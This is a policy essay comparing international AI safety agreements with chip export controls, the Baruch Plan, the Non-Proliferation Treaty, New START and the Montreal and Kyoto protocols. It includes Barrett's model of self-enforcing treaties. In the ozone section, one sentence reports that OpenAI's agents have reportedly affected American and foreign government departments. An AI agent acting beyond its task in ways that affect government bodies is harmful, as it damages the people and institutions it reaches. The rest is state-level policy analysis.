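The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would repeat the approach of 1982 by giving allies a few months to match American limits on deep ultraviolet machines or face American enforcement. The Dutch government has rejected it. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so complying would cost far more than most Cold War embargoes did. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) attributes CoCom's weakening in the 1970s partly to the many exceptions the United States itself sought. Critics of the MATCH Act similarly complain that the US government lets Nvidia sell AI chips to China while asking the Dutch to stop selling machines.

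CoCom probably slowed Soviet technology, but nobody can say by how much. The Soviet Union fell years behind in computing, and its decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines kept it behind. Central planning would have held back its computer industry even without an embargo, and Soviet agents obtained much of the technology that CoCom restricted. The controls did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from signing major arms treaties in 1972 and 1987.

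### Whether the leverage could buy an agreement

Washington can use chip controls to deny China chips or as something to trade, but these purposes conflict because lifting a control ends the denial. A control is useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to give it up, and its bargaining value may not last. In the earlier example, the leading state gained ten points in a deal by cutting its rival's fallback by 20. If Chinese substitutes restored five points of that fallback each year, the gain would be gone after four years. A state that means to trade its controls for safety commitments should therefore do so early.

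That argument assumes that the controls drive the substitution. If China would build its own chip industry at the same speed anyway, Washington loses nothing by using its leverage now. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in 2025 for selling China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Such dependence would also help to enforce an agreement, because Washington could threaten to stop the sales. Weak H200 orders suggest that Beijing may not accept this dependence, although the rentals make the evidence hard to interpret.

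Supporters of strict controls reply that denying China chips is worth more than any promise it might make, because denial protects the American lead and whatever time for caution that lead allows. They also think control over chip supplies could slow a state that later breaks an agreement. That would require the allies' cooperation. Pax Silica includes most of the important suppliers, but its members have not agreed to cut anyone off for unsafe AI development.

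Distrust is a real drawback of the controls, but it has not stopped diplomacy. Trump and Xi met three days after the November rule appeared and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. A more serious problem may be that Beijing cannot tell what would end the pressure. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat meant to change an opponent's behaviour must come with an assurance that compliance will stop the punishment. Rush Doshi, a China official under President Biden, attributed the November rule to a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China rejects the allegation. Huang resigned but returned to his post within two weeks, after Trump intervened. If controls tighten because of a scandal in Washington, Beijing has little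 reason to expect that promising to test Chinese models will loosen them.

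## Nuclear control: the American offer of 1946 and the two-power bargain of 1968

In 1946 the United States was the only state with the atomic bomb, a stronger position than chip controls have ever given it. It offered to give the bomb up if every other state first accepted international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two rivals agreed on a nuclear treaty in 1968, and it has lasted, largely because it requires restraint from other states. Proposals for governing AI often borrow from both episodes, although the episodes dealt with very different problems.

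### The offer of 1946

In September 1944, two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States on nuclear weapons within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such warnings led to a detailed plan for international control. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed it in March 1946, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the experts who drafted it.

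The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspection alone would fail, since a country with its own uranium plants could always claim a peaceful purpose. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the raw materials and run every dangerous plant. States could still do research and generate power with material the Authority supplied. In his speech to the UN that June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American delegate Bernard Baruch said that if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, seeing anyone else do it would be an "unambiguous danger signal".

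The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If the system collapsed, each power could seize the plants on its own soil, and none would start far ahead. The report also relied on "denatured" fuel, which the experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. It did not mention punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US government history, the drafters left it out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

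Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress trusted him, made punishment central to his plan. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and said that no state should be able to veto it in the UN Security Council. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its remaining knowledge only once the controls were working. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and made surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, one of the first steps.

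Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council, with its veto, would oversee the agreement.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) described the vote in the New York Herald Tribune as a triumph for the American plan, with the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan never took effect.

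### Why the two sides could not agree

Each plan required the other side to take the first serious risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium and nuclear facilities while the United States was still making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said these secrets were the only two cards the Soviet Union held, and that Washington wanted to see them before deciding whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

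Smaller, matched steps would have required less trust. In the earlier example of a leader's promise, the follower had to be 80% sure the leader would keep its promise, because it would be left with only 20 points if the leader walked out. If it were left with 35 points, being 50% sure would be enough. But matched steps were hard to design when one side had bombs to give up and the other had only information, which it could not take back.

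Inspection was a related problem, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where to attack the Soviet Union. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Stalin was also determined to have the bomb. His confidence that he could catch up, or compensate with a larger army, probably contributed more to his refusal than how close he was to getting one. Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains the refusal partly by that closeness, but this seems overstated for 1946, when his engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. A collection of Soviet documents, Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, indicates that Stalin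 and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

The United States was reluctant too. It had sent most of its troops home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Many officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A country that overestimates its lead sees little reason to make concessions.

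Quarrels over eastern Europe and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies in the bomb project, deepened the distrust. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and both governments were negotiating for propaganda. They think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. This is convincing, because a fairer order of steps would not have changed Stalin's mind, and even if he had been more willing, the Americans would still have wanted the bomb to balance his army. The veto probably mattered least, although it dominated the public debate. As Acheson and others pointed out at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the other states would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever the UN's voting rules.

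The United States could not dictate terms even while it alone had nuclear weapons. Some Americans called for threatening Moscow with atomic attack unless it accepted the Baruch Plan, but the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and its planners did not know where to find many of their targets. The monopoly ended in August 1949 with a Soviet test that surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The two powers' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

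### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the period for lessons about powerful new technologies, including AI. Their most hopeful finding is that a plan to hand a decisive weapon to an international body became the official policy of the only state that had it. A frightening technology and a sense of crisis can quickly make such ideas respectable, but support for them can be shallow. Baruch and his advisers backed international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, and dropped it when the Soviet Union refused them.

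Technical experts shaped the proposals, but their opponents could dismiss them as politically naive. Scientists who might have lobbied for international control instead spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They also warn that offering to co-operate can, for example, reveal secrets or weaken one's bargaining position.

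The comparison between nuclear control and AI control rests on a single case, and the records are much thinner on the Soviet side. Some differences make AI control look easier. The great powers today know far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and their interests conflict less completely. Most of the differences make it look harder. Governments owned early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did at Hiroshima, but the worst accidents that people fear from AI have not happened. A state that can already survive an attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, while nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

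*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some have revived the idea of an international body with control over the technology. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a leading AI project would have rivals close behind it, because even the strict security at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed, did not keep the key ideas from leaking. The project would therefore have little time for safety work if it left that work until the end.

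### The bargain of 1968

By the mid-1960s, unlike in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping the bomb from other states. China's first test, in October 1964, strengthened that interest. Moscow worried most about West Germany, which might have gained a share in nuclear weapons through a planned NATO fleet. Washington let that plan lapse. The two rivals had already agreed on a partial test ban in 1963. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature the following July.

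The treaty lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons but bars them from helping others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN, check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

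These terms avoided the problem that had defeated both plans in 1946. Neither superpower had to destroy a bomb or admit an inspector, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. Each gained whenever a third state gave up the bomb. The treaty therefore required little change from the two states that wrote it, but potentially a great deal from everyone else.

Non-nuclear states had their own reasons to accept the bargain. If two neighbours would each rather live without the bomb as long as the other does too, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, and inspections can reassure each that the other is complying. Many non-nuclear states also relied on a nuclear ally for protection. The IAEA had existed since 1957, so the negotiators did not have to create an inspectorate from scratch. West Germany and other industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets,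 so the standard inspection agreement of 1971 limited routine visits to selected points in each plant. AI companies are likely to object to inspections for the same reason.

### What the treaty achieved

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, still calls the treaty an effective tool, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026).

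It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. Many members never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is little evidence of the treaty's effect, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. American security guarantees kept some others from building one, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop programmes that could have led to weapons. The treaty probably helped by making such pressure legitimate and by giving states a way to prove that they were not building weapons.

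The treaty's failures are fairly clear. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. France and China, both nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992. The treaty could therefore work for two decades without two of the main powers, although China is widely believed to have helped Pakistan build its bomb.

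India has long objected that the treaty is discriminatory because it permanently favours the states that had tested a nuclear weapon by a set date. The treaty also sets no deadline for the disarmament it promises. Global stockpiles kept growing for almost twenty years after 1968, and fell only when the Cold War eased and the two largest powers made separate agreements with each other.

### The end of New START

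The last of those agreements, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Its expiry ended more than 50 years of limits on the two largest arsenals, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

The inspections had stopped well before the limits ended. Russia suspended them during the Covid-19 pandemic and formally withdrew from checks and data exchanges in 2023, yet both governments said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, said the United States had its own intelligence to tell whether Russia was complying.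 Satellites can count missile silos and bombers but reveal much less about what runs inside a data centre, so an AI limit would probably not last as long without inspections.

President Putin offered in September 2025 to extend the treaty for a year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never officially replied. It now wants any new agreement to include China, while Russia wants Britain and France included too. China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, and forecasts put China at about 1,000 by 2030. A state that is catching up has little reason to accept a limit its rival reached long ago, unless the limit leaves it room to grow or the state fears the race more than being behind.

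American and Russian negotiators agreed in February that they needed new talks and would restore contacts between their armed forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August. At the end of September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The two states let their last limits lapse despite half a century of practice in arms control, so a first agreement on AI between less experienced partners could be at least as fragile.

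### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI suggested that the world might need an equivalent of the IAEA for advanced AI, which could vet safety standards, restrict deployment and track computing power. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea a month later but noted that only member states could create such an agency (TRT World, *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*). No such agency exists, and *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) renews the case for one, arguing that the UN has concentrated on how people use AI and has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an agency is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

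The IAEA mainly checks states' accounts of their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, using cameras and seals to help. For plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This method works best at declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then drew up an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

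The IAEA cannot force its way into nuclear sites or punish states. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency could only report this to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The negotiators of 1968 had thus accepted the veto that Baruch had rejected. Iran had an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when American forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A memorandum between Washington and Tehran a year later provided for IAEA supervision, but Grossi had to point out that supervision required inspections, according to JNS's *Grossi* (2026). The agency's access depended on the memorandum and on pressure from states.

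AI would be harder to account for than plutonium, because a thief can copy a model without leaving anything missing from the inventory. The closest equivalent to nuclear material is probably the advanced chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on development that needs very large numbers of these chips because it looks relatively feasible to verify. Such checks would detect the largest training runs but miss copies of a finished model.

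Chips also have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium does. The same data centre may serve hospitals, shops and a dangerous training run in the same week, so inspectors would have to judge what the chips were doing. The rules would also go out of date quickly. The IAEA took about six years to agree on its additional protocol after the discoveries in Iraq, and anyone writing AI rules in 2020 could not have used the most capable systems of that year as a guide to those of 2026.

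Private ownership looks like a smaller obstacle. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that bodies such as the UN are poorly suited to direct participation by companies and often oppose it. But the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, because the governments that joined the treaty require their companies to let inspectors in. An AI agency could work the same way if the American and Chinese governments were willing.

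The nuclear precedent helps least with the main difficulty, which is whether the leading powers would accept controls on themselves. The NPT does not require the nuclear powers to accept inspections, though all five have offered some of their civil plants. An exact copy for AI would require inspections of every country except the United States and China. It might stop dangerous systems from spreading, which both countries could want, but it would not slow the race between them. An agency with authority over the leading powers would be much closer to the Baruch Plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites a precedent for each article, acknowledges that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

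A weaker agency is easier to imagine. Accascina points out that developers already submit models to American and British testers voluntarily, partly because the results give them something to show critics, and asks why other countries should not get the same assurance. The IAEA also began modestly, and for its first decade it mainly inspected plants and material that suppliers would sell only if they were inspected. The method is still in use. After signing a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, Saudi Arabia was preparing to give the agency more inspection powers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*. Washington could similarly attach safety conditions to its AI exports. But so far it has presented those exports mainly as a way to win customers, and buyers who dislike the conditions can download a Chinese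 model instead.

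## Ozone and climate: why one treaty bound the largest power and the other did not

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the two states that wrote it. In contrast, the United States, the largest power, pushed for binding limits on itself in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Ten years later, the Kyoto Protocol set limits on US greenhouse gas emissions, but the United States never ratified it. In both cases, gases released in one country harmed people everywhere, and nobody could force a government to join. A simple economic model explains why treaties like these usually achieve little and helps show what the negotiators at Montreal did differently.

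### Why at most three states stay in

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how much states can achieve by treaty when no third party can enforce it. In the simplest version of the model, all states are identical. Each unit of pollution that any state removes is worth *b* to every state. Removing *q* units costs a state *cq*²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

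A country outside the treaty gains *b* from each unit it cuts, and the *q*th unit costs it *cq*, so it stops at *q* = *b*/*c*. In a treaty with *k* members, each member counts the benefit to all of them, *kb*, so it cuts *k* times as much, or *kb*/*c*.

Suppose one member leaves:

- It now removes only b/c, which is (k − 1)b/c less than before.
- The k − 1 remaining members stop counting its benefit, so each removes b/c less. Together that is another (k − 1)b/c.
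- The total therefore falls by 2(k − 1)b/c. Each unit was worth b to the state that left, so it loses 2(k − 1)b²/c.
- Its own costs fall from k²b²/2c to b²/2c, which saves it (k² − 1)b²/2c.

No member gains by leaving if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2, which means k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side of the last expression equals (k − 1)(k − 3), which is zero or negative only when *k* is 1, 2 or 3. So at most three states stay in, regardless of the total number. The table shows the result when *b* and *c* both equal 1.

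| Members | Loss from leaving | Saving from leaving | Does a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 | Yes |

One hundred such states would remove 100 units in total without a treaty, 106 with a treaty among three of them, and 10,000 if all 100 co-operated fully.

Changing the assumptions can produce larger groups of signatories, but not always better results. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) finds that many states may stay in an agreement if the cost of removing each extra unit of emissions rises more and more slowly. In its example, however, the 23 of 100 states that sign remove almost nothing. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gets a more hopeful result by adding investment in clean technology. A state that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so others demand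 larger cuts from it in the next negotiation. States therefore invest less when agreements are short. If one state stays out, the others may choose a short agreement in the hope that it will join the next one. The prospect of a short agreement with less investment gives that state a reason to join at the start.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept states in

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States used nearly half the world's CFCs at the time. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays.

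The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States went on to lead the negotiations because it expected to gain enormously. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made these estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Who carries out the treaty's cuts | US benefits | US costs | Net US gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
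| All parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

In Barrett's model, the benefit *b* was so large compared with the cost *c* that the United States had reason to make deep cuts even outside the treaty. The benefits came mostly from preventing skin cancer and cataracts up to 2165, so their size depends on how much weight one gives to people not yet born. The EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but a separate study by the president's economic advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, and it helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration. Sunstein reports a rough estimate of more than $900 billion in net benefits worldwide by 2060.

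The costs of limiting CFCs were low because substitutes were expected soon. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had told the Senate that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986, after progress on substitutes, it supported international limits. A worldwide limit would create a market for its new products, and DuPont warned that unless the agreement was broad, production would move to countries outside it.

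European governments resisted controls for longer. Britain in particular was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, a large CFC exporter. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 strengthened the case for action, and bills in the US Congress in 1987 added pressure because they would have restricted imports from countries that did not match American controls. That September the negotiators settled on a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, about halfway between the freeze Europe wanted and the 95% cut the United States had proposed.

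The treaty also had a minimum participation clause, which allowed it to take effect only after ratification by 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. It could hardly take effect without the main producers, so a government that ratified early did not risk making cuts while its rivals made none.

Once the treaty was in force, its members had to ban trade in CFCs with states outside it. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains how such a ban changes states' incentives. Suppose joining leaves a state with a net loss of 6 points, and each member's trade ban takes 1 point from an outsider. If the treaty has four members, a state will stay out, because it loses 4 points that way and would lose 6 by joining. Once there are more than six members, a state does better by joining than by free riding, and each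 new member makes free riding worse. The remaining task is to get more than six states to join together, which the minimum participation clause helps to do.

The ban was credible because members lost little by carrying it out. It did not cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. The treaty required members to consider banning these goods too, but they later decided that this was impractical because customs officers cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board.

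Poorer countries needed a further reason to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90% of the CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch to substitutes. More money would be available if China and India joined, and both did within two years. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that rich states could afford such payments because the benefits were so much larger than the costs. Barrett adds that payments don't remove the enforcement problem, because the rich countries must now keep paying as well as cutting.

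Sunstein and Barrett disagree somewhat about what made the treaty work. Sunstein puts more weight on national self-interest and notes that many states cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on stopping production from moving abroad. The EPA's projections support Barrett's view over the long run. The agency projected that the ozone layer would shrink by 50% by 2100 with no controls, by 49% if only the United States acted and by 1.2% under the treaty. Self-interest explains why the United States led, but the result depended on countries whose use of CFCs was still growing, and they needed the fund and the threat to their trade as incentives.

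The treaty also quickly became stricter. In 1990 its members agreed to stop using CFCs completely by 2000. This is good evidence that a modest agreement can be a first step, though falling costs and a penalty for non-members made the later steps easier.

### What Kyoto lacked

Climate diplomacy also started modestly, with a 1992 UN convention that set no binding targets, largely because the United States opposed them. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, since it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President Bush rejected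 it for the reasons the Senate had given.

The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. The Clinton administration's early analysis expected this to raise a typical family's energy bill by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, a figure Sunstein considers greatly exaggerated. He gives more weight to the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated a total American cost of $325 billion, more than ten times that of the Montreal Protocol after adjusting for inflation. Their estimate ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Influential studies found that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied.

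Other countries had agreed to less than it seemed. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but they had already fallen to 70% of that level. Germany promised a cut of 8% but had already achieved 10%, because East German industry had collapsed. Developing countries, including China and India, promised no cuts.

Sunstein's explanation has critics. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that national totals of costs and benefits do not reliably predict what Washington will do. Daniel Magraw, in a comment published with a shorter version of Sunstein's article (2008), objects that ozone and climate are too different for a simple comparison. Both objections have some force, but neither undermines Sunstein's point that the largest American producer expected to profit under Montreal, whereas most of American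 industry expected to pay under Kyoto.

Kyoto's minimum participation clause was too weak to require American membership. At least 55 states had to ratify the treaty, including rich countries that had produced at least 55% of the rich world's carbon dioxide in 1990. The American share was about 36%, so the others could just reach the threshold if Russia joined. A participation clause gives bargaining power to any state whose membership is needed to meet it, and Russia ratified only after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The treaty took effect in 2005 without the largest emitter.

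The Kyoto Protocol had no trade ban on non-members and no effective penalty for members. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving. Canada left in 2012. Barrett faults the negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables and leaving enforcement for later.

Montreal has done more than Kyoto to reduce greenhouse gases, because CFCs also warm the planet (Barrett, 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*). In 2022 the Senate voted 69–27 to ratify an amendment to Montreal that limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. American companies already made substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons, and countries that did not ratify the amendment would eventually face trade restrictions. The Senate was therefore willing to limit greenhouse gases in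 a narrow treaty that favoured American producers.

### Paris and the climate club

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach to Kyoto. Almost every state joined, including China and India, because each chose its own target. Members must submit targets and report on their progress, but have no legal duty to meet the targets. According to *‘Incantatory’ governance*, Japan had already suggested voluntary pledges with an international review in July 1991, as a compromise between European demands for binding targets and American objections to them.

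Modest terms can achieve more than strict ones. If the members in Barrett's model count only half the benefit that their cuts bring to the group, each cuts less than a strict treaty of the same size would require, but six states stay in rather than three. With *b* and *c* equal to 1, the six members together cut 12 units more than they would without a treaty, compared with six units more for the three members of the strict treaty. Harstad calls this general finding "modesty may pay". But in a world of 100 states, total cuts rise only from 106 units to 112, while full co-operation would bring them to 10,000.

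The Paris Agreement's terms were modest and close to what American negotiators had wanted since 1991, but the United States still left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Leaving relieved it of few burdens either time. This suggests that weak terms may not be enough to secure American participation in an AI agreement.

Nordhaus has proposed a climate club to combine strong terms with wide membership. Members would charge a common minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Like Montreal's trade ban, the tariff would make membership the better choice. *Earth stewardship* suggests that such a club could in time bring in every country. But a general tariff also hurts members, and non-members may retaliate. The European Union charges importers only for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, such as steel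 and cement, which puts much less pressure on outsiders.

### Whether AI safety pays the leading state at home

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. It suggests similar arrangements for AI but warns that AI develops faster and brings more immediate competitive advantages.

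The United States would arguably gain from making its AI models safer even if no other country, including China, did the same. American companies run most frontier AI, just as American industry and consumers once accounted for nearly half of CFC use. Americans are also among the likely victims of an accident, since OpenAI's agents have reportedly affected American government departments as well as foreign ones.

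The objection is that giving up CFC sprays did not leave the United States vulnerable to any other country. If American developers slow down alone, China may take the lead, and an American government may fear that more than an accident. The benefits of slowing down are also harder to see. Skin cancer was familiar, and government economists could quantify it, while Trump has dismissed the idea that AI could kill everyone.

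Whether international co-operation on AI safety can succeed probably depends on the measure. Protecting model weights from theft and testing models before release would benefit the United States even if nobody else did them. A slowdown would probably benefit it only if China slowed down too.

Barrett's limit of three members is less of an obstacle for AI, because there are only two leading powers. His assumption that states are identical matters more. Suppose that *c* is 1 and each unit of safety is worth 1 to China but only 0.5 to the United States. If each acts alone, their payoffs are 1 and 0.625. If they choose the safety levels that maximize their combined payoff, China's rises to 1.875, but the American one falls to 0.375. The United States would refuse unless China compensated it with something worth at least 0.25. China could do so and still come out ahead, perhaps by opening its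 markets or guaranteeing supplies of minerals. In this model, a state needs compensation if it values safety less than about 71% as much as its partner does. The calculation assumes that each state's efforts add up, so it doesn't apply to weakest-link tasks.

### Trade in chips and cloud services as the sanction

Advanced chips look like a good equivalent of Montreal's trade ban, since every frontier developer has to buy them or rent them through a cloud service. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites evidence that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and can be enforced. It also notes that Trager and others propose using trade as an incentive. Under their proposal, states would refuse to sell chips to countries without certified safety rules or to buy goods that those countries produce with AI.

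Denying chips would probably work well against a middle power, which cannot easily make its own and would gain little by building frontier AI outside the rules. It would work less well against China, because American export controls already deny it the best chips. The United States could offer to sell China those chips as a reward for joining, but threatening to withhold them would add little.

Trade restrictions would also do little to bind the United States, which controls much of the supply. Other states make essential parts and machines, but they would lose their largest customers if they cut off American companies. At Montreal the leading state wanted the treaty and used trade to bring in the others, so that case doesn't show that trade can bring in a leading state that objects. A ban on buying goods made with AI would also face the same problem as the circuit boards, since a report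 or a design rarely shows whether AI helped to produce it.

A minimum participation clause would at least protect those who sign from having to hold back alone. By the early 2025 estimates, a treaty that took effect only when it covered 90% of the world's AI computing power could not start without both the United States and China. But either country could then block the treaty or demand major concessions for joining, as Russia did with Kyoto.

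### Whether restraint would cost as little as giving up CFCs

Some AI safety measures look as cheap as replacing CFCs. Companies can report incidents, test models and guard weights while still selling their products. Those that already do so may want the law to make their competitors do the same, as DuPont wanted worldwide limits on CFCs once it had made progress on substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome an Australian requirement to report incidents.

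A limit on AI capability looks more like a limit on carbon emissions. It would hold back a technology that governments expect to raise growth and military strength, and there is no substitute with the same benefits but without the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the danger to that of nuclear weapons but the economic sacrifice to that of environmental rules. He proposes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which states would raise in steps. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set conditions for when development could safely continue. A temporary cap would require less sacrifice than a permanent one, especially if safety researchers used the time well.

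Finke assumes that violators would risk little beyond their reputation. He thinks this risk could be enough to make governments comply if they fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Canada accepted the damage to its reputation when it left the Kyoto Protocol, which suggests that the risk would not be enough for governments that are less afraid.

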